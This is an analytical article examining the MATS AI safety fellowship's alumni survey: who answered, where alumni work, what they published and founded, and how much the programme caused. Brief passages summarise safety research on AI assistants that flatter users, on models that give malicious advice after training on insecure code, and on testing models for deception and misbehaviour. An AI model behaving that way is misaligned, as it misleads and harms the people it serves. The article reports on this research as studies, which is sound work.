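# Where MATS alumni went, and what the programme's impact analysis shows

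## What is MATS, and how did it survey its alumni?

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to start working on AI safety. It pairs each participant with a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides their project for about three months, and covers the participant's living costs during that time. The name originally stood for "ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars", but the programme now mostly uses the acronym alone. The nonprofit that runs it is now called MATS Research and has offices in Berkeley, California, and in London, according to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

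AI safety research is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Some concerns control, which means building safeguards that work even if the system's goals turn out to be wrong. People in the field contrast safety research with capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful.

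The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier labs or, often among MATS staff, "scaling labs", do both. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because they do both, an employer's name doesn't show which kind of work somebody does, and the work itself can be hard to classify. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS, discussed the unclear boundary between the two kinds in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

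### The programme and its growth

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). SERI wanted more people doing "alignment theory", meaning reasoning about alignment from first principles more than running experiments. According to its announcement that December, SERI asked the teachers of an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those it chose to study for ten hours a week over six weeks. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, did all the mentoring and judged a written piece from each participant to decide who would go on to two months of research.

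The first full-scale programme followed in 2022, with 31 participants and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page. MATS's retrospective on Summer 2023 reported 60 participants and 15 mentors. For Winter 2023-24, MATS reported 63 participants and 20 mentors, though it lists 23 mentors by name. Summer 2025 had 98 participants by MATS's count, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 120 participants and 100 mentors, the largest programme so far. By September 2026, MATS's home page gave a total of 631 participants since 2021. Programmes have also become more frequent. MATS scheduled an autumn one for 28 September to 4 December 2026, and the next starts in January 2027.

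MATS called its participants scholars for most of this time, and now calls them fellows. The participants in one seasonal programme form a numbered cohort. Winter 2021-22 was 1.0 and Summer 2023 was 4.0. Participants receive a monthly stipend to live on, which MATS has set at $6,400 for Winter 2027, on top of housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. A mentor typically gives each fellow at least an hour a week, and staff called research managers help plan the project and keep it moving.

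Many participants want to continue after the main programme, often because they have only just begun to get results. They can apply for an extension, a further period of funded research with less frequent mentoring. Each extension is numbered after the cohort it follows, so 5.1 came after 5.0. According to MATS's retrospective on 5.1, that extension ran for four months, from April to July 2024, and had 36 scholars, up from 26 in 4.1. Extensions now last six to twelve months, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply.

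The main programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in Summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, to 4.3% in Summer 2025. The alumni survey covers only the early years, so it describes a much smaller and less selective programme than today's.

### Who ran the survey and who answered

After MATS published its Summer 2023 retrospective, a reader asked which scholars and research had mattered most. MATS replied that a scholar's research and career are hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the programme. It said it had begun surveying alumni of past cohorts and would report on them separately.

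That report, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, appeared in autumn 2024. MATS credits a primary author who posts under the name utilistrutil, and says Laura Vaughan and Kali Richards helped analyse the data while Juan Gil and a colleague who signs as yams helped edit. Kidd scoped and managed the project. MATS was evaluating itself, and the report ends with an appeal for donations. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and MATS printed criticism from its alumni alongside the praise, but no outsider designed the questions or chose which answers to quote.

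The survey covered people who had completed one of the first four programmes, from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. MATS collected the answers in early to mid 2024, about two years after the first cohort finished but well under a year after the Summer 2023 cohort did. The published percentages pool all four cohorts, even though the earliest alumni had had far more time to publish a paper or change jobs.

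Seventy-two alumni answered the survey, a response rate of 46%. That implies a population of about 157, of whom some 85 did not reply. The results could therefore have non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. For example, alumni who had left AI safety may have been less inclined to respond.

The respondents' education looks typical for MATS. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of them, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. In the Summer 2023 cohort, 37% had a bachelor's or less, 40% had or were studying for a master's, and 23% had or were studying for a PhD. The comparison is rough because it uses a single cohort and counts current students differently. Similar degrees are also weak evidence about whether the people who replied had done better in their careers than those who didn't.

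### What the questionnaire asked

Some survey questions covered facts that an outsider could check, such as whether a person had published anything. Others asked alumni to judge how much MATS had contributed, which required them to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to them without the programme. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who never attended, so it offers only these estimates of the programme's effect.

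The questions about current work were mostly factual. Alumni classified their own work by ticking one or more categories, which included "Working/interning on AI alignment/control", "Conducting alignment research independently" and "Working/interning on AI capabilities", and they also described it in their own words. When a reader asked where safety jobs at the labs fitted in, MATS answered that people in those jobs generally chose the alignment category and that some also chose capabilities. None of these categories identified an employer. MATS acknowledged that the survey's information on workplaces was incomplete and said it was looking up each person's job separately, usually from public sources.

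The main survey question about job applications was whether alumni had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. People who had applied for many jobs but never got past the first round were therefore grouped with people who had never applied. Those who did get further could say what the outcome was, whether MATS had contributed, and how. The possible contributions included better research or technical skills and "legible career capital", meaning credentials that an employer can easily recognise.

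The publication questions followed the same pattern. Alumni first reported whether they had published alignment research during or since MATS, and what type. Posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much informal alignment research appears, counted as publications, as did conference papers. Alumni then judged how MATS had affected the publication. They could say that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had brought it forward by one to six months or by more than six, or that MATS had made its quality "somewhat higher" or "much higher".

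In a more open question, alumni could report "other impactful outcomes of MATS", such as founding an alignment organisation or volunteering to help the field grow. A note beside it said that most people would probably leave it blank. The wording implies that MATS caused whatever they reported, since it asks for outcomes *of MATS* and not simply for things they had done. Alumni then described the programme's influence by choosing from much the same options as for publications, and they could choose more than one. One person who had organised two conferences reported that probably neither would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. Perhaps the two speed-ups applied to different conferences, but an event that would never have happened can't also have happened sooner, so answers like this one are hard to add up.

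Alumni also rated the parts of the programme. 82% called their peers either the "most valuable part of MATS" or a "significant portion of value added", and 72% said the same of mentorship. Alumni listed the kinds of professional connection they had made, most often a research collaborator. They also reported what stipend they would have needed to take part, and 30% said they would have taken part without one.

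That last answer should be read with caution. When MATS discussed earlier responses on the same subject, it pointed out that alumni already know what the programme was worth to them, and that anyone who found the stipend too low would never have become an alumnus. The amount of the stipend is also unclear. The *Alumni Impact Analysis* gives the Summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, but the Winter 2023-24 retrospective gives it as $40 an hour, or $6,400 a month on the same conversion, and dates the cut to $4,800 to the following winter. The retrospective is more likely to be right, because it explains how MATS arrived at the lower rate.

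MATS asked alumni whether the programme had "a negative effect on any of the outcomes" they had listed. Limiting the question to listed outcomes was a weakness, because someone with no job offer or publication to report had no outcome to complain about. Some alumni answered more broadly anyway. One wrote that the whole experience had been slightly negative and had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another thought a former engineering job would have taught them more about engineering. Many others answered "no".

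MATS asked alumni open-ended questions about their career plans and told them to spend no more than five minutes answering. The questions covered what kind of work they had in mind, their "theory of change" (how they expected the work to do good), and how they weighed immediate impact against gaining experience. MATS published a selection of the replies without sorting them into categories, so they illustrate the range of plans but not how common each one was. MATS did count the answers about what help alumni still needed, and found that 46% would have valued introductions to research collaborators and 39% job recommendations.

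### Denominators and corrections

The analysis reports nearly all its results as percentages, but those percentages are of different groups of people. The easiest figure to misread is the 64% who accepted a job offer. Of the 72 respondents, 54%, or 39 people, had applied for a job and got past a first interview, and the 64% is a share of those among them who also gave details. If all 39 gave details, 25 people reported accepting an offer, which is about 35% of respondents. If some didn't, the number is lower. The remaining respondents didn't necessarily fail to find work, because many may already have had a job or a PhD place and never applied for anything.

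MATS also corrected the analysis after publishing it. The first version listed five alumni as working on capabilities, but two of them had not completed the programme before Winter 2023-24, so MATS removed them as outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three had first filled in the form in September 2024, too late for the data behind the charts and statistics. MATS left their job descriptions in the text for transparency but did not count these two alumni in the percentage.

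MATS decided against adding the two late respondents to both the numerator and the denominator because it judged that this would mislead. Several other alumni from the first four programmes had also answered in September or later, so including only the late respondents who had ticked "capabilities" would have exaggerated that category's share.

A similar slip may explain an oddity that remains in the text. MATS says that 20% of respondents submitted an additional outcome in answer to the open question, then refers to "these 16 respondents". But 16 out of the survey's stated sample of 72 is 22%. No whole number of people out of 72 rounds to 20%, since 14 gives 19% and 15 gives 21%. Sixteen people would be 20% of a group of about 80. MATS doesn't explain the difference. Late answers could have been included in this count too, or somebody may have rounded loosely. The gap is only two percentage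 points, but it is a reason to treat the survey's percentages as accurate only to within a person or two.

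## How many alumni work in AI safety, and for whom?

MATS reported that 78% of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey (56 of 72) were working on alignment. Of these, 35 (49% of respondents) chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 21 (29%) chose "Conducting alignment research independently". In autumn 2025, MATS reported a similar share, 80%, for a larger group of alumni.

The two results partly support each other, but they cover different people and use different definitions of the field. Neither shows how many alumni work at frontier labs.

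### What counted as alignment work

The 49% mixes interns with permanent staff, so the share of respondents with a settled job in alignment was probably lower.

The 29% is harder to interpret because an independent researcher has no employer and usually lives on grants or savings. MATS said scholars' funding for the Spring 2024 extension generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which both made grants for AI safety work. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a page of comments from LessWrong, Kidd regretted that scholars had to write highly competitive grant applications so early in their careers. He wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding, without "6-month grant timelines looming over them".

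Alumni had very different feelings about working this way. One told MATS about ten project ideas they planned to pursue independently, starting with the quicker ones. Another had been applying for AI safety positions for years, seemingly without success, and now found short-term grants too stressful. A third called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Respondents could report that they were still doing alignment research whether or not they had found a job doing it, so the 78% includes more people than those with jobs in the field.

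The other 16 respondents ticked neither box. Judging by some of the job descriptions MATS published, they hadn't necessarily left the field. One person was a postdoc working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. That student could reasonably have ticked either alignment box or neither.

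MATS corrected the share of respondents who said they worked on AI capabilities from 7% to 1.4%, or one person. Adding back the two alumni who had answered late would raise it to three out of 74, or 4.1%.

MATS also published how those three people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another worked at Anthropic on both alignment and pretraining. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, and it is central to making models more capable, so at least part of their work was capabilities work. The third person worked on startups meant to improve AI safety, which sounds more like safety work, at Entrepreneur First's "def/acc" incubator. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people. MATS did not say which of the three people it had counted in the 1.4%.

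With numbers this small, the way one person interprets a tick-box can double or halve the result. I put more weight on the possibility that capabilities researchers were less willing to answer a survey from an AI safety programme.

### The alumni who did not reply

About 85 of the roughly 157 alumni didn't answer, so the true share working on alignment could range from 36% (56 of 157) if none of them did to 90% (141 of 157) if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't rule out anything in between. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as the respondents to be working on alignment, about 33 of them would be, and the overall share would fall to 57%.

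Looking alumni up on LinkedIn, personal websites and staff lists can reduce this problem, because the count can then include most of those who ignored the survey. MATS had begun doing this by late 2024.

The 80% that MATS reported in an autumn 2025 call for applications may come from that work, though MATS did not say so. MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were "working on AI safety/security", including more than 200 at organisations it listed "and more". It did not explain how it had counted, how many alumni the percentage covered, or what the other 20% were doing.

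The first four programmes had about 157 alumni, Winter 2023-24 had 63 participants, and Summer 2024 had 90, according to Kidd. That makes about 310 people, or slightly fewer if some took part twice. On that basis, about 250 alumni were working in AI safety or security in 2025 and about 60 were not.

If the 80% is right, the survey's lower bound is also very unlikely. Even if every participant from the two later programmes was working in the field, about 95 of the 157 earlier alumni (60%) would still have to be in it. If the earlier alumni were in the field at the same 80% rate as everyone else, about 82% of those who didn't answer the survey would be in it, slightly more than among those who did, and non-response bias would have made little difference.

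This is only a rough check, because people could have entered or left the field between the two counts. The definition also changed, from "alignment/control" and "alignment research" in the survey to the broader "AI safety/security" in the 2025 figure. For example, one survey respondent who was working on AI policy in the US government might not have ticked an alignment box but would probably count as working in AI safety.

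Public profiles can be out of date, and independent researchers may not have one that describes their current work. Job titles can also be uninformative. One respondent was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" on a team led by Evan Hubinger, who had mentored the first MATS cohort. The respondent described this as alignment work, but no one could have known that from the title alone.

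MATS repeated the 80% figure when it advertised the Summer 2026 programme. On the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows and that "about 80% of alumni" now worked directly in AI safety or security. In a mailing-list announcement, it applied the 80% only to those who had graduated before 2025. The second version matches the 2025 statement, so the figure was probably the old result and not a new count. Applying it to all 446 fellows gives about 357 people, over 100 more than the original claim supports.

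MATS seems to think its data needs work. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what fellows go on to do. The job, described in *Impact Analyst* (2026), includes consolidating historical data and designing checks on the information MATS collects, such as review by a random sample of informed evaluators. MATS wrote that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". The 80% is credible as a rough figure, but nobody else can check it until MATS publishes the method.

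### What happened in the first few months

A smaller follow-up looked in more detail at what alumni do soon after leaving. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 scholars in the extension that followed the Winter 2023-24 programme, about five months after the extension ended in July 2024. The 2024 survey did not include their cohort.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were doing none. The first two groups together make up 83%, close to the 78% and 80% in the larger counts. MATS did not say whether its 80% includes people who work on safety part-time. If it does, this follow-up suggests that the full-time share could be well below 80%.

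MATS also broke the group down by occupation. Six people were doing independent research and four were pursuing PhDs. One was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, and one had co-founded a safety organisation. Three had no employment, which MATS defined as any paid position in a company, university or other programme.

The number who had joined an existing organisation is less clear. MATS said in its summary that 6%, or one person, worked at a technical safety organisation, but later in the report it said that about 17%, or three people, had found work at "established orgs". Both could be true if the larger figure includes jobs outside safety. The three could be the person at the safety organisation, the one in industry, and one who MATS said had joined a frontier lab in a technical role unrelated to safety.

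MATS treated the three cases of unemployment as a partial failure of its own support for people leaving the programme. It thought some scholars had no backup plan when their first choice fell through, and some lacked technical skills or research experience. It also said there were fewer jobs than people who wanted them.

These results come from half of a small group, and MATS warned about response bias. If none of the other 18 scholars were working full-time on safety, the true share would be 31%, and if all of them were, it would be 81%. The scholars were also selected, since MATS had accepted 72% of applicants for the extension, so they might do better than the average participant. But five months is a short time to find a research job, and some had probably found one by MATS's 2025 count.

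### Who employs them

The 2024 survey was not designed to find out who employed alumni. Among the respondents, 39 had got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS, and at most 25 had accepted an offer. Since 35 were working or interning on alignment, at least ten of them had reached their position in some other way. They may have had the job before MATS, founded the organisation, or counted a PhD as work.

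The written answers do show the range of places where alumni worked or studied:

- **Frontier labs:** Besides the future member of Hubinger's team, two of the alumni who ticked "capabilities" worked at Anthropic.
- **Nonprofits:** One person worked with the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of how goal-directed systems reason.
- **Government:** One worked on AI policy for the US government. Kidd said separately that several alumni worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.
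- **Universities:** Several were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers.
- **Startups:** One was co-founding a for-profit AI safety company.

These are examples that alumni or MATS staff happened to mention, so they don't show which kind of employer was most common.

In 2025, MATS named similar kinds of organisations: three frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), UK AISI, the think tank RAND, and three organisations that study or test AI systems from outside the labs (Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research). MATS left the list open-ended and gave one total for all of them, "200+", which doesn't show how many people were at frontier labs.

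Independent research seems to have become less common. If about 250 alumni were working in the field and at least 200 of them were at organisations, no more than about 50 (20%) were independent. In the 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 people doing alignment research (38%) were independent. Some of the early alumni had probably found jobs by 2025. MATS may also have counted differently, for instance by treating a grant-funded researcher at a shared office as part of an organisation.

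Many alumni wanted to work at a frontier lab, but at first few managed it. Most of the extension scholars had this aim, but in its follow-up MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a lab and did. Several had tried and failed. In a separate survey near the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 respondents worried about having enough technical experience. Some said that top labs asked for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering. Between 30% and 50% raised problems with visas or location, such as the lack of jobs outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

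Part of the difficulty may be the kind of safety work that labs need. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes safety research at the labs from implementation, the work of building safety measures into products. An engineer doing implementation might have to make a model less likely to produce harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. A few months of mentored research is poor preparation for these jobs, though it may help a lot with getting a research position.

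### Should lab jobs count as safety jobs?

A reader asked MATS how the survey classified safety roles at labs and what percentage of scholars had gone on to work at labs in any role. Kidd replied that people on lab safety teams generally chose the alignment category, so the 78% includes people whose employers also build the most capable AI models.

Whether that is a problem depends on one's view of the labs. The case for counting these people as safety researchers is that they do safety research, some of which requires access to a lab's own models and systems. The person joining Hubinger's team hoped the work would inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere. They also hoped to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab and build savings.

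Someone who thinks the labs are creating most of the danger will see the same job differently. On that view, good safety staff may improve a lab's reputation and make its products easier to sell, which helps it build more powerful models sooner. Staff can also move from a safety team to a capabilities team without changing employer, and a few jobs, like the one that combined alignment with pretraining, involve both kinds of work from the start. Someone with this view could accept every number in the survey and still think 78% overstates the share of alumni who are making AI safer.

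I think the reader was right to want a separate figure. It would let people on either side of the disagreement about labs work out the total they care about, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement. MATS would have to report how many alumni work at each lab and how many of those are on safety teams. Kidd told the reader that MATS would share its own research on workplaces separately. The 2025 announcement named the three labs but didn't give the number of alumni at any of them.

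## What have alumni published and founded?

Of the 72 alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 49 (68%) had published alignment research during or since MATS. By late 2026, MATS credited its participants with more than 220 publications and said that about one in ten alumni had co-founded an AI safety start-up. These claims are easier to check than the ones about jobs, because anyone can look up papers and companies. People in the field disagree much more about how well such counts reflect the value of the work than about the counts themselves.

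### What the early alumni published

The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%. MATS doesn't say what this is a percentage of. The base was probably the 49 respondents who had published, because 22 out of 49 rounds to 45% and no whole number out of 72 does. In that case, about 31% of all 72 respondents had posted research on LessWrong. These posts vary a lot, and nobody has to review them before they appear.

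Some early alumni also published at academic conferences. Nina Panickssery, from the Summer 2023 cohort, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology, for *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Johannes Treutlein, from Summer 2022, had a paper at UAI 2023, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. The paper was about how to reward forecasters for honesty when their forecasts can change what happens. Both later joined Anthropic, according to MATS's home page.

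Several influential papers came out between August and October 2023, before the fifth cohort began. One was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is computing. The researchers trained a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. By an automated measure, these features were easier to interpret than those found by other methods. They also let the researchers identify more precisely what caused the model's behaviour on a test task.

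Meg Tong, another MATS participant, co-wrote *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The paper found that five leading AI assistants all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their training probably contributed, because it rewards answers that people prefer. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

### How much alumni credited MATS

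When MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. 10% said MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said MATS had made the quality "much higher".

If the base is again the 49 people who had published, 38 of them, or 53% of all respondents, thought their publication might not exist without MATS. Five people reported a gain of more than six months, seven a smaller gain, and four a much better publication. These last three numbers may be low, because people who thought their publication might not exist otherwise had little reason to tick those options too.

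MATS also reports only the combined total for "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance that the work would not have happened could honestly tick "possibly". Whether either answer is good evidence that MATS caused the publication is a separate question.

Later groups published at similar rates. In the Spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 75% of scholars had published results in some form, including forum posts and code, and that conferences accepted 57% of those. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It published a breakdown for 106 of these people, all from the Summer 2023 cohort or later. The rows add up to about 64% who reported a publication and about 33% who reported a paper at a top-tier conference.

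Much of the variation between cohorts arises because recent alumni have had less time to publish. About 36% of people whose latest programme was 8.0 or its extension had published anything, compared with about 77% of the earlier groups. MATS warns that the survey was opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

### What the citation totals include

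The 2024 report includes a count of publications but not of citations, which MATS began advertising later. In autumn 2025, MATS reported more than 115 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, with over 5,200 citations. By spring 2026, MATS had reached 200 publications and 12,300 citations. Its home page now lists more than 220 publications and over 19,000 citations, while its application page still lists 215 publications and 17,000 citations.

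Citations more than tripled in about a year, while publications roughly doubled. New papers usually need time to attract citations, so much of the increase in citations probably came from citations of earlier work. Some of the growth in publications may come from a broader definition, since MATS changed its wording from "arXiv papers" to "research publications". Its list of research now includes at least one essay, on how to distribute wealth after AI replaces human labour.

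MATS also reports an "organizational h-index", which rose from 32 in autumn 2025 to 59. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* publications have at least *h* citations each, so 59 MATS publications have at least 59 citations each.

The h-index of 59 puts a rough limit on how evenly the citations can be spread. Of the 220 publications, the 161 outside the top 59 can have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,500 in total, so the top 59 must have at least half of the 19,000. Their real share is probably much higher, because most of the other papers are unlikely to have close to 59 citations. A few very highly cited papers could account for a large part of the total without raising the h-index much.

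The totals also include a lot of work by people who were never MATS participants. MATS (2025) linked its December 2025 citation total to a Google Scholar profile. Such profiles count all of a paper's citations, however many authors it has. MATS identifies one of the sycophancy paper's 19 authors, Tong, as a fellow. The last author, Ethan Perez, is a MATS mentor.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has eight authors, including one fellow, Daniel Tan. It found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving malicious advice. The author list of such a paper doesn't show how much of the work the fellow did, though it may have been a great deal. The citation total is therefore best read as the reach of research that MATS participants took part in.

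### The organisations alumni founded

The best-known organisation from the early cohorts is Apollo Research, a London-based group that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was in the Winter 2022-23 cohort and has since become a MATS mentor. In the 2024 report, MATS quotes the claim that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

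Hobbhahn's explanation on MATS's home page is that founders need to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who share their research interests and are pleasant to work with. At MATS, the future colleagues could watch each other's research develop without committing to anything.

Jesse Hoogland, a participant in the same cohort and its extension, is executive director of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. This approach, called developmental interpretability, draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how models learn from data. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training and went on to help organise two conferences, from which the research agenda emerged.

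Hoogland was less certain about the counterfactual. He told MATS that it was "very hard to say", that something like the agenda would probably have come about anyway, and that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The "we" might mean MATS or Hoogland and his collaborators.

The two founders were also judging different things, so they could both be right about their own case. Hobbhahn was talking about an organisation, which depends on particular people meeting, while Hoogland meant a line of research that somebody else could have started. Apollo's kind of research might have happened elsewhere even if Apollo had never existed.

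MATS published statements from founders of two more new organisations. A founder of Cadenza Labs, an alignment research group, thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. A founder of PRISM Eval ticked "possibly" for the same question, and reported that MATS had made the outcome much better and brought it forward by more than six months.

Some founders have since moved on to other work. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval and built an automated system there that finds ways to make models misbehave, but is now starting another company, WeaveMind. Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022 and again the following winter, founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project. Kay Kozaronek is working on AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with people who work on AI safety.

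MATS said in 2025 that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded "active AI safety/security start-ups". That is roughly 31 of about 310 people. The number of companies could be smaller, because alumni who started one together are each counted. The figure doesn't show how often these start-ups fail, because it excludes companies that have closed.

In January, MATS (2026) put the number at over 30, using the broader description "AI safety organizations or research teams". Its examples include Apollo, Timaeus and Leap Labs, an interpretability company founded by alumna Jessica Rumbelow. It also names Theorem Labs, one of several AI security companies that raised venture capital in 2025. Later in the year, MATS repeated the 10% figure for start-ups but lowered its figure for alumni working in AI safety or security from 80% to 75%.

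### The dispute over what the outputs are worth

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Kidd argued that the field needs many more founders, and that it gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who build organisations. By his figures, MATS fellow applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and mentor applications 2.2-fold, but the number of researchers put to work was growing only 1.25-fold. New organisations could take on more researchers. Kidd, a founder himself, acknowledged a conflict of interest and called the post a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

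He also said he didn't understand the worry that fast growth would dilute the field, since selective programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that selection becomes harder as a programme becomes more desirable, because more people learn to look like good candidates. Habryka thought it was obvious that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said that by the end of a recent programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

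Kidd disagreed, pointing to MATS's falling acceptance rate, which by Summer 2025 was about 7% even among applicants who completed every stage. MATS had also become more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in 2022 and 27% for the next programme. He said mentors' ratings of participants, coding test scores and job placements had all improved, though he had no charts ready to show.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence here. Habryka's theory predicts that it will fall, because a prestigious programme attracts more people who mainly want the prestige. Mentor ratings are more relevant, but Habryka suspected they were rising because MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill. Kidd accepted that explanation. He said that more and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research well, which he considered "a feature, not a bug". He described a shift from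 theoretical to empirical research, in which participants spend more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy.

The two men therefore agreed on much of what had changed but disagreed about whether it was good. The 2025 alumni survey gives Kidd's side a little support on research output. Among respondents whose latest programme was Summer 2023, 70% had published and 30% had a top-tier conference paper. The figures for Winter 2024-25 were the same, although those alumni had about a year and a half less to publish. But each group had only ten people, and publishing faster doesn't show that someone understands the risks or has chosen an important problem.

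One alumnus who attended both the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 programmes thought quality had gone down slightly. The 2023 cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Some 2025 participants seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This account is milder than Habryka's and suggests that he was exaggerating or had met an unusual sample.

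One MATS mentor said that most of the projects at a recent poster session seemed "shallow", and that few seemed to be heading towards a deep understanding of how intelligence works. Participants need something to show future employers, so a finished project helps their careers more than three months of thinking, even when that is what their mentor wants. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship largely thinking about AI safety, which produced only some blog posts but seemed to lead to deeper thinking later. For the latest cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to work that way.

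This objection applies to the publication figures. A participant could add a paper to the count by running a quick experiment, but would add nothing by spending the programme thinking about a hard problem. The pressure to choose quick, publishable work exists throughout academic research, but it may be stronger in a twelve-week programme where participants also compete for extension funding.

Another commenter, Jeremy, complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. Jeremy later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, and said he mostly disagreed with the wider field about which research matters.

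People disagreed mainly about whom the companies would end up serving. Habryka expected that young people encouraged to start an "AI safety" company would often build training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error, and sell them to frontier labs. A company might claim that its product makes models more truthful when its main effect is to make them more capable. One defender of such work answered that training models to lie less and behave more predictably would make real misalignment easier to notice.

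Kidd said he knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. MATS names neither Mechanize nor Calaveras among the alumni companies in its calls for applications.

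## How much of this did MATS cause?

Most alumni who answered the survey believe MATS helped them, and a few credit it with their whole career in AI safety. But nobody has published a comparison with similar people who didn't attend, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What alumni said MATS did for them

MATS asked alumni who had got past a first job interview how the programme had contributed. Of the 39 respondents in this group, 49% (probably about 19 people) said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% (probably about 15) said it had given them legible career capital, and 8% (probably about 3) said it had contributed nothing. One alumnus wrote that the skills and workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment".

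Alumni also valued the people they met, and gave peers and mentorship high ratings. When MATS asked about connections, 63% said they had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, though 15% had made none of the kinds it asked about. One alum had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. Another said the main benefit was a better picture of the field, which they had absorbed from seminars, peers and people at parties and couldn't credit to anyone in particular. Mentors generally added least when they had little time or little experience of mentoring.

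Some alumni described drawbacks. Besides the former engineer who might have learned more by staying where they were, one person had slightly strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated. Another said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took a lot of time away from research. A third would rather have attended in 2024 than in 2023, because by then they had learned more machine learning on another course. They worried that having attended once would count against them.

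One of these respondents said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this change was for the better. If they are right, MATS had a very large effect on their career, but that doesn't show that it improved the outcome for AI safety.

### Why alumni can't settle the question

An alumnus who got a job after MATS can describe what they learned there, but has to guess whether they would have learned it somewhere else. People who enjoyed the programme and made friends there may also overestimate how much it helped them, and may have been more likely to fill in the form. The same problem affects the answers of the 78% who thought their publication might not exist without MATS, and the statement that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without it.

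More usefully, MATS asked participants in its Winter 2023-24 programme what they might have done that winter instead, and their answers included independent research. For someone who would have spent those months on alignment anyway, the effect of MATS is the difference between working with and without a mentor. That could still be large, but it is smaller than the difference between doing alignment research and doing none. These answers are forecasts, but they have the advantage that participants gave them before knowing how their careers would turn out.

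### The people who would have come for nothing

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited how 17 training programmes in the field measure their results. The auditor thought the most significant finding in the MATS survey was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. The results MATS reports may therefore be a selection effect, meaning that its alumni do well because it admits people who would have done well without it.

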